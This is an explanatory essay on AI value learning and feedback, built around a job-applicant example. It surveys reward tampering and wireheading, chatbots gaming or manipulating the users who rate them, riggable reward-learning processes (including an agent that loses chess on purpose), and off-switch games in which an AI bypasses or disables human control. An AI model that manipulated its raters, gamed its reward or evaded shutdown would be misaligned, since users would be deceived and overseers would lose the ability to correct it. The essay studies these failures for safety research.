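# When an AI influences the people who give it feedback, and why people are not ideal agents to learn from

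## How AI systems learn from people, and what they assume about them

Many AI systems get their goals from people. Developers collect ratings, choices, corrections or demonstrations and train the system towards whatever these seem to favour, instead of writing the goal in code. Researchers call the wider task value learning, which means using people's behaviour, ratings or statements to work out what they want, so that an AI can pursue it. The approach is appealing because, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) notes, a formula for a complex task is very hard to write, yet people can often recognise a good result.

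An AI system that learns from a person can do better by its own measure if it changes that person. The usual methods also assume that the person is a rational agent with fixed preferences, which people are not. These problems make each other worse, because when someone's wants are unstable and hard to infer from their behaviour, it is hard to tell whether an AI has learned them or altered them.

### An assistant and its user

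For example, a woman named Nora might use a chatbot to help with job applications. She pastes in a cover letter, the chatbot comments on it, and she presses thumbs up or thumbs down. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, which a learning system tries to make as large as possible. Here it could be +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, so the chatbot's policy determines its comment on any letter Nora might paste. One possible policy is to praise every letter, and another is to point out each letter's weakest paragraph.

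Regret is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy. If the best policy would earn 80 points over a hundred letters and the assistant earns 50, its regret is 30. Regret depends on the reward function used to measure it. A policy of constant praise may have no regret if the reward is based on thumbs-up ratings, but a great deal if it is based on job interviews.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents on rewards. Everitt and Hutter (2019) describe the standard setup in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. The reward function R(*s*) scores each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. For chess, the designer can write R in one line,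 with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nobody can write down a function that scores cover letters this way, so the reward function has to come from Nora.

One way for an AI system to learn from people is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their actions. If Nora cuts the adverbs whenever she edits her own letters, the system infers that she dislikes adverbs in letters, without her having to rate anything.

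Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses judgements instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Annotators, usually paid, compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. One variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons. Another, Constitutional AI, relies on principles written by people.

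Companies also have an interest in training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users like Nora. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons: the feedback is free for the provider, satisfied users are good for business, and a model can fit itself to each person's tastes. This kind of training also means that the model is scored by the same person it talks to.

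### Three places to interfere

The word wireheading comes from a 1954 experiment. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes how a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain. Everitt and Hutter add that the rats kept pressing and forgot to eat and sleep. An AI wireheads when it raises its measured reward by interfering with what produces that reward, instead of doing the intended task. AISafety.info's *what is wireheading* compares this to a counter in the agent's head that tracks how well things are going. Something turns the counter up, but the goal remains unachieved.

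Everitt and Hutter distinguish the several parts of the process that produces the reward. They use "reward hacking" as the broad term for obtaining reward without doing the task. It includes gaming, where the agent exploits an existing mistake in the reward process, and tampering, where the agent changes the process. Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, so the reward is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks.

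An agent can tamper with the reward function. Suppose two tiles on the grid hold the function's settings, +1 per diamond and −1 per rock, and standing on a tile flips the sign of its setting. The agent gets the most reward by flipping the setting for rocks and then filling the goal area with all the diamonds and rocks it can find.

An agent can tamper with the feedback that trains its reward function. In this version, the user's settings for diamonds and rocks aren't written down, so the agent learns them by asking either an expert or a fool. The expert answers correctly. The fool is happy with anything and answers +1 for both items. A naive reward model treats either answer as correct. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and the user's true setting for each type of item is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that asks the expert collects only what the user values. It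 collects the diamond half the time and the rocks half the time, so it earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 on average, and the user gains the same. An agent that asks the fool collects all four items and earns 4 every time, but the user's average gain is zero.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to its reward function. If the reward function's only input is a camera view of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds in front of the lens and collect full reward for an empty floor. Everitt and Hutter cite a real experiment in which an agent that was supposed to grab an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human viewer as if it was holding the object. The categories overlap a little when a person does the judging, because tricking the person's eyes also influences the feedback.

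An agent can influence the people who give it feedback without any malice. Everitt and Hutter draw each set-up as a diagram with an arrow from every item to whatever it affects, then look for chains from the agent's actions to its reward. In the feedback case, one chain runs from the action to the person's answers, then to the learned reward function, and then to the reward. Where such a chain exists, influencing the answers is another way for the agent to increase its reward. Influence is not suspect if the answers can affect the reward only by guiding the agent's own later actions, because the agent then gains only by making the answers more informative, for instance by asking Nora a clearer question. Some training designs remove the harmful chains.

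An incentive in this sense is not enough to predict what a trained system will do, because that also depends on the algorithm, the data and chance, as Everitt and Hutter acknowledge. They study incentives as an indication of how agents would behave in the limit of growing capability.

### The weather AI

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explores what counts as wireheading by imagining an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for raising air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire that leads into the counter, or threaten the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It might also seize the world's barometers and set them to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. In Everitt and Hutter's scheme, the counter and wire are part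 of the process that computes the reward, the threatened people are part of the feedback, and the barometers are part of the inputs.

Armstrong then has the AI fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure. The result is nothing like the better weather people wanted, so he calls it a failure of alignment, meaning that the AI did not do what people intended. But he does not think it is wireheading. By his definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates some narrow channel that is supposed to measure the goal and no longer does so afterwards. A barometer counts as narrow because it is tiny compared with the atmosphere, while the carbon dioxide acts on the same scale as the goal itself.

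He admits that the boundary is vague. If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. One reader objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, so the middle cases may never arise. Another asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other failures, since a reward function that matched the real goal would fix them all. The reply was that different failures may need different solutions. In a comment on the post, Everitt preferred to speak of tampering with the measurement of a goal.

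For a system that learns from ratings, the most relevant case is the one in which people are threatened, because the narrow channel used for measurement is someone's judgement.

### Exploiting a person and changing a person

Everitt and Hutter describe three ways an AI could influence feedback that are subtler than threats, and they classify all three as feedback tampering. A robot that can collect rocks more easily than diamonds asks its user a leading question, promising that people who choose rocks will enjoy a luxurious afterlife. A social network that aims for "likes" wears down users' intellectual integrity until they like whatever it shows them. An AI invents a drug that makes people happy and ready to approve of anything.

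Williams and colleagues, who trained chatbots on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down, thought "feedback tampering" was too strong a term for what they saw. They reserve it for deeper, more lasting manipulation, such as changing someone's preferences or values. They use "feedback gaming" to mean winning favourable feedback by exploiting weaknesses the person already has. They concede that the mathematics can describe the same behaviour either way, but the distinction is still useful. An assistant that praises a poor letter because Nora enjoys praise is gaming her feedback, and a run of rejections may still show her that the letter is poor. It would be tampering if it spent months persuading her that all criticism is hostile. Asking her again later wouldn't help then, because her judgement would have changed.

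Both can involve manipulation, which is hard to define. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) propose that a system's message is manipulative if the person's response benefits the system and came about because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, gave them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or put them under pressure. The benefit can simply be a higher reward. They leave out intention because nobody knows how to establish it for a machine. The definition is broad enough that a graphic warning about the dangers of smoking could count as manipulation, which they accept because they would rather notice such cases than miss them.

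The word "wireheading" can also refer to something an AI does to itself or to a human. An AI that wireheads itself turns up its own counter without changing the people around it, so Nora would still notice that the assistant had become useless, whatever its score. If it wireheads a human instead, it acts on the person's sense of satisfaction, as the drug does, and the person sincerely reports being content. If that person also supplies the feedback, the AI's score rises too, and the person no longer sees any reason to complain.

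### The idealised agent

A designer who uses feedback as evidence of what a person wants needs a model of how wants turn into behaviour. The usual starting point is expected utility. A rational agent gives each possible outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest sum. Suppose Nora can choose between two replies to her letter, candid criticism and praise. Criticism has a 60% chance of leading to a much better letter, worth 3 to her, and a 40% chance of helping only a little, worth 0.5. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2. Praise is certain to be worth 1, so a perfectly rational Nora always chooses criticism.

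Real people slip, so researchers add noise. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones and makes purely random mistakes. The probability of choosing option *a* is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(βQ(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the value of the option or, in a longer task, the total reward the person can expect after taking that action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β = 1 and the criticism and praise have values of 2 and 1, the two terms are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so Nora picks the criticism 73% of the time and the praise 27%. At β = 0 she picks each half the time. At β = 3 she picks the criticism 95% of the time, and as β grows further, her chance of picking the praise approaches zero.

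A learning system uses the formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If Nora picks criticism over praise in 73 cases out of 100, the system computes, with β = 1, that criticism is worth ln(73/27) ≈ 1 more to her than praise. Only the difference matters, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same split. A β of 2 and a difference of one half would also fit her choices, so someone has to fix β or estimate it separately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the Bradley-Terry model, the common version for pairs, amounts to β = 1.

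According to *Human irrationality* (2021), the Boltzmann model is the most popular model of random error in work on inferring rewards. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out a principled defence of it. Suppose a designer knows only that people do well enough on average without being perfect. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, which means it assumes nothing further about how people choose.

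An idealised agent is a person modelled as having one stable reward function and making choices that maximise it, apart from random error. A designer who treats such a person's ratings as a guide to what they want relies on four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

A common assumption is that a person has a single, fixed reward function. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe a hidden reward function as the premise of RLHF, or at least as a reasonable modelling assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the standard version goes further and treats all annotators as sharing a single preference mechanism. Ghafouri and colleagues think this picture is roughly right when people understand the question in the same way, already hold a view, and answer through an interface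 that doesn't distort it. A choice between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer plausibly meets these conditions, but contested questions of value often don't, since people may make up a preference on the spot. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice that their stated preferences had been swapped.

The system assumes that a person's choices maximise a reward function, apart from random error. Random errors cancel out over enough comparisons, but if most raters share a bias, more data only makes the system more confident in the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues try to correct for this by varying β. A language model estimates the probability that bias influenced a given choice, and the higher the estimate, the closer β is set to zero. A choice that is probably biased then counts for little, but the system still can't learn from it what the person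 would have chosen without the bias.

Researchers disagree about how well a single number, β, can account for human irrationality. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a β learned from data can approximate many known systematic biases, and that setting β too high is especially harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) maintains that no amount of noise can account for all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. These claims can both be right, because a well-chosen β helps when a bias only makes someone's choices reflect their preference less reliably, but not when the bias reverses the preference. For any β above zero, the formula implies that the option people choose most often is the one they value most.

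Another assumption is that the person knows enough to judge what they are rating. Nora may give a thumbs up to a confident claim about notice periods that she has no means of checking, and the system then learns to sound right to her. A rater's beliefs about the AI matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a rater who prefers one path because she wrongly expects the trained agent to behave optimally. If the agent falls short, her preference can push training towards a worse policy, and a study with human participants confirmed that such beliefs affect what people prefer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption to cover someone who is still finding out what they like, though it still requires that they eventually do. In its model, the person's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a current estimate in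 place of the true reward, and the total error of the estimates grows more slowly than time, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

These systems also assume that the AI doesn't influence what people want or how they answer. The Boltzmann formula has no term for what the AI did to the person before they chose. Everitt and Hutter include one by making the probability of a piece of feedback depend on both the person's true reward function and the current state of the world, which reflects what the agent has done so far. If a designer leaves out the state, the system treats answers the AI has influenced as though it had not influenced them. Including the state is hard because someone must specify in advance how every kind of influence changes people's answers. The system cannot learn this from the feedback, since the true reward function never appears in the data. Checking the other three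 assumptions would not catch the problem either. If the assistant has talked Nora into valuing praise above everything, her ratings may still be perfectly steady, free of random slips, and based on accurate knowledge of how much praise she is getting.

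## A child who chooses which parent to ask: steering what one is told to want

An agent can influence its feedback without changing anyone's mind. In the example from Everitt and Hutter, the diamond-collecting agent only had to ask the fool instead of the expert. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this kind of choice in general. An agent that learns online works out its reward function while pursuing it, whereas developers usually separate the two stages. Learning online lets a person stay involved and correct the reward function when the agent finds a loophole in it, but the person's answers then also affect how high the agent can score.

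Their running example is a child who is unsure whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child chooses one parent to ask and accepts the answer as final. A child who ends up wanting to be a banker gets a reward of 10, and one who ends up wanting to be a doctor gets 1. These rewards measure how well things go by the standard the child ends up with. The banker's reward is higher because that standard is easier to meet, not because banking is the better career.

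### A rule that turns answers into goals

A history is the record of an agent's actions and observations. Here it has one action and one observation, so there are four possible histories: the mother says "banker", the mother says "doctor", the father says "banker", or the father says "doctor". A reward-learning process is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the history *h* is complete:

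P(R | *h*)

The child's rule assigns probability 1 to the banker's reward function if the answer is "banker" and to the doctor's if it is "doctor", no matter which parent answers.

This definition includes many processes that few people would call learning. Armstrong acknowledges in *learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, that the definition even includes an AI writing down its own reward function.

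The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) Σ P(R | *h*) R(*h*)

The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over reward functions. The agent scores each history by the reward function it would hold at the end of it. It can therefore raise its score by doing well at its goal or by ending up with an easier goal.

### One rule, three beliefs about the parents

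Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on the child's prior, the probabilities the child assigns beforehand to the four possible pairs of answers. Armstrong and colleagues keep the rule fixed and change only the prior.

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |
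| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable, but influenceable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. For example, a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. In ordinary learning, if you think a hidden coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, looking at it will make you certain, but you can't expect in advance that looking will favour heads. Armstrong compares looking at the coin with picking it up and turning it over. Turning it over still resembles learning on paper, because your last look predicts the coin's final state perfectly, but you decide what that state will be.

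A small change in an agent's abilities can make a process riggable. In *rigging is a form of wireheading*, Armstrong describes a bot that guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who know the password. If the bot can only send users a fixed request for the password, it can't affect who knows it. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them in. One reader replied that knowing a password is a poor proxy for having permission to enter. That is fair, but the proxy worked until the bot could send any message it chose.

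A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts outside the agent's control. The history then just helps the agent find out which world it is in. Formally, there must be some way of assigning reward functions to worlds, P(R | μ), such that

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | *h*)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds μ. If the parents agree, the assignment is easy: the banker's reward function in the world where both would say "banker", and the doctor's in the world where both would say "doctor". Asking either parent reveals the same fact.

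A process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as it is when all four pairs of answers are equally likely. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the child becomes certain of the banker's reward function, which must then be the right one in every world consistent with that answer, including this one. If the child asks the father instead, the same reasoning makes the doctor's reward function the right one in this world. The process is therefore influenceable, because no single reward function can be right in this world under both conditions.

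In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested describing the difference in the language of medical trials. The agent's choice has no effect on average in an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case in an uninfluenceable one. With four equally likely worlds, switching parents changes the child's career in two of them, in opposite directions, so the changes cancel out.

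The balance holds only while the child considers "mother banker, father doctor" exactly as likely as the reverse. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong imagines that the child finds a parent's diary before asking anyone. If the diary reveals that the mother favours banking, asking her leads to banking for certain, while the father is still equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the process has become riggable. Armstrong contrasts this with a ghost who has firm views about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Finding the ghost's diary would also change the odds of hearing "banker", but equally for both parents, so the child would still gain nothing by choosing between them.

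### The chess player who loses on purpose

Even without a diary, an agent can exploit a process that is only unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays White and gets a reward of 1 if White wins. If the coin lands tails, it plays Black and gets a reward of 1 if White doesn't win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the pieces.

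With or without the swap, the agent has a 50% chance of getting the reward function that favours White, so the process is unriggable. But the swap breaks the intended link between the side the agent plays and the side it should help, so the agent is always rewarded when its own side does badly. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, as long as the set of possible worlds is large enough. The counterpart has the same probabilities for every observation and the same expected reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal. Bad incentives therefore carry over too. The chess process is unriggable, and in its uninfluenceable counterpart the agent still does best to throw the game.

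But the "facts" in the counterpart can be very strange. For the child with four equally likely worlds, in one version of the construction, the right reward function in the world where both parents would say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. The averages are correct, but neither parent meant that. An uninfluenceable process therefore gives people what they want only if they would accept the facts that fix the reward function as settling the matter.

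A reader of *learning and manipulating learning* raised a related objection. Suppose the reward function counts how much the agent's teacher smiles, and the agent can't influence which reward function it ends up with. The learning process is unriggable, but the agent can still score more by drugging the teacher into smiling. The reader concluded that unriggability needs further constraints, probably from a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The objection doesn't affect the theorems, which concern how an agent acquires its goal. An agent with a securely acquired goal can still manipulate people if doing so serves that goal.

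### Paying to hear the easier answer

Riggable processes also allow behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. For example, the child might know that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but lose one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

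Asking the father is better by both reward functions. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1. A child who maximises the final score therefore accepts the penalty and asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, which means that the agent follows one policy even though another would certainly score higher by every reward function the process could produce.

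They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Their result for riggable processes uses relabelling, which replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves weighted averages and leaves the structure of the learning process unchanged. A process is riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. So an agent with a riggable process may behave sensibly under its current rewards, but some other rewards in the same structure would lead it to sacrifice reward.

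The proof builds a case like the one in the table above. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected reward functions. The new rewards make every reward function rate the second action exactly one point above the first. But when the agent judges each action by the goal that follows it, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. The agent therefore takes the first action, although every reward function favours the second.

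### The robot on the grid

To see these problems in a learning agent, Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a four-by-three grid. A robot starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one to its south, its father one to its west and its mother two to its east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, and the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The first parent the robot reaches determines its career. Until then, its reward function is an equal mix of the banker's and the doctor's.

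The robot learned by Q-learning, a method in which an agent estimates the total reward it can expect from each action in each state and revises the estimates as it gains experience. The researchers defined the right career as whatever the mother would say. They compared a standard robot, which must ask a parent to settle its goal, with a counterfactual robot, whose goal is whatever its mother would have said if it had asked her. They ran each setup 1,000 times.

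When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual robot went straight north and earned 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard robot could have predicted the mother's answer just as well, but under its rule only an answer it has heard can make it a banker. It walked to the mother and back before collecting the money, which took five moves and left it with 9.5. Going straight north would have scored higher under both reward functions, so the robot sacrificed reward with certainty by taking the detour.

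When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the counterfactual robot fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The standard robot asked neither parent, which kept half of its reward function the banker's, so it took the money and scored itself ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have named.

Armstrong gives another example in *learning and manipulating learning*. An AI has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. One of two guards always tells the truth, and the AI will accept that guard's answer once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful. It is already 98% sure and expects the answer to be "cake", but death is easier to provide. Under this seemingly sensible standard of proof, the AI's best policy is to stop investigating while it is still slightly unsure, or to take control of the truthful guard before it reaches 99%.

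The remaining failure occurred with an unriggable process. When all four pairs of answers were equally likely, the standard robot asked the father because he was closer. Asking him and reaching the money or the stethoscope took three moves, so by its own measure the robot earned 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. The counterfactual robot had to go to the mother, which took five moves, so it averaged 5.0. But the parents disagreed half the time, and whenever they did, the standard robot collected the wrong object and earned −0.3, which made its true average 2.45.

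That figure depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority. If they had chosen the father, the standard robot would have been right to ask him. The experiment does show that the robot chose its authority by walking distance, which has nothing to do with which parent is right. When the parents always agreed, both robots asked the father and averaged 5.2. The robot has only 36 possible states, so these runs illustrate the theory but provide little evidence of how often larger systems would behave this way.

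### The envelope

The counterfactual robot uses a remedy that can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with the example of an envelope. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function that was in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change what the envelope contained then, so it can only try to find out. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put it inside. But if it must maximise whatever people would have written had they never switched it on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery is no evidence of what they would have written.

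In general, the designer picks a default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. In each world μ, the right reward function is the one that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed the default:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(*h* | π₀, μ) P(R | *h*)

The sum runs over histories. The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so they can't affect the result. In the grid, the default was to take three steps east, which leads to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

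Everitt and Hutter compare this approach with methods that infer a person's hidden reward function from behaviour, as an AI does in an assistance game. Those methods rely on the designer to specify in advance how influence changes people's answers. A counterfactual agent instead has to predict what people would have said under the default, which it can learn to do from experience as long as people would respond to events the same way in the real world and the imagined one.

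The designer must still choose the default in advance, and that choice can determine the result. If the default in the grid had led to the father, his answer would have been correct by definition. If it had led to neither parent, the reward function would have remained an even mixture, and the robot would have gone for the money even in a world where both parents would say "doctor". That process would be just as uninfluenceable. Someone must also define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to work out what would have happened, which Armstrong and colleagues link to the symbol grounding problem of how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. Everitt and Hutter point out that an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process might still forcefully interrogate its user to learn the reward function sooner.

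The remedy becomes harder to apply when people's preferences would have changed anyway. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines a version that judges each moment by the preferences the person would have had then if the AI had done nothing. The AI then has no reason to make someone easier to please, but it may still change them while serving the preferences they would have had. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep that ambition without ever acting on it. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. An AI that follows the preferences he would have had if left alone will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

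Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding the AI to change how a person's preferences develop at all. In most of their examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing. They acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real system.

### Correction is also influence

The remedy also conflicts with the reason for keeping a person involved. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process is almost certainly riggable. People's corrections depend on what they see, which depends partly on what the agent does. Designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance to make the process uninfluenceable. But they let the agent learn from people because they couldn't specify the goal in advance and expected to find mistakes along the way.

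If Nora's assistant pursues whatever she would have wanted without it, it gains nothing by teaching her to love praise. But it might show her openings in a field she had never considered, and she might decide to apply there instead. She wouldn't have changed her mind without the assistant, so the counterfactual reward function still rewards the assistant for pursuing her old plan. Everitt and Hutter list among the method's drawbacks that the agent may ignore a real update from its user if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. If the assistant accepted Nora's new decision, its reward would depend on a change it had helped to cause, and it could gain by steering her towards goals that are easier to satisfy.

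Accepting only the changes Nora would endorse requires a judgement about which influences are legitimate, and the formalism doesn't supply one. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise process could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to specify and to change at run time.

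## An assistant that knows it does not know what its user wants

An AI would have less reason to steer people's answers if the answers were only evidence about something already settled. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game between a human and a robot. Both players receive the same reward, determined by the human's reward function, which only the human knows. Researchers call such games assistance games, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the simplest kind.

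The reward R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action, and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. θ is drawn at random before the first move and does not change afterwards. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human. Its learning process is therefore uninfluenceable by construction.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning differs from an assistance game in two ways. A robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning would want coffee itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game makes coffee for the person. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as though nobody is learning from them, but someone who knows a robot is watching may slow down, explain a step or show it where the spare coffee is.

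A person can benefit from giving up a little to teach a robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a human who makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human considers only the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth only 1, but a robot that takes this as a sign that she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

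These games are hard to solve because the best action for each player depends on how the other will interpret it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the requirement that the human be rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft without showing it the goal, which could be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. When it worked with a simulated human on structures it had not seen in training, the assistant built about 27% of the goal structure itself.

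### The off switch

An ordinary agent takes its reward function for granted and loses reward when someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable the switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 work, jokes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and his colleagues argue that an agent should instead try to maximise the human's reward while remaining uncertain what it is, and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Such an agent has reason to ask questions, because the answers improve its estimate, and to defer to someone who knows more about the goal. It also has reason to accept being switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad.

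*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tests the argument in a game with one decision. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose Nora's assistant has drafted a job application. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that sending it is worth 2 to her and a 30% chance that sending it is worth −3, perhaps because she has decided against the job.

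| The assistant | If sending is worth 2 | If sending is worth −3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it at once | 2 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for Nora | 2, because she allows it | 0, because she stops it | 1.4 |

Waiting beats the next best option by 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the human is rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps only because Nora's decision depends on what she wants. If she approved 70% of drafts at random, waiting would be worth only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the assistant would do better to send the application without asking.

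If Nora is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she allows a good application 88% of the time and stops a bad one 95% of the time, so waiting is still worth 1.19. But if the assistant is 95% sure that the application is good, sending it at once is worth 1.75 and waiting only 1.67. The assistant therefore sends it without waiting for her, although it would have waited if she never made mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning can lead an AI to take control from any adult it considers irrational enough.

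When the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer to the human grows with its uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also consider humans with limited rationality and conclude that an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

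A designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because an assistant with no idea what Nora wants wouldn't know which application to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this problem gets worse as the number of options grows. They also acknowledge that in their game the switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

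The game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove this assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values:

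| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it averages 2, so overall they average 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, which gives an average of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses the user when it has old code, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goals.

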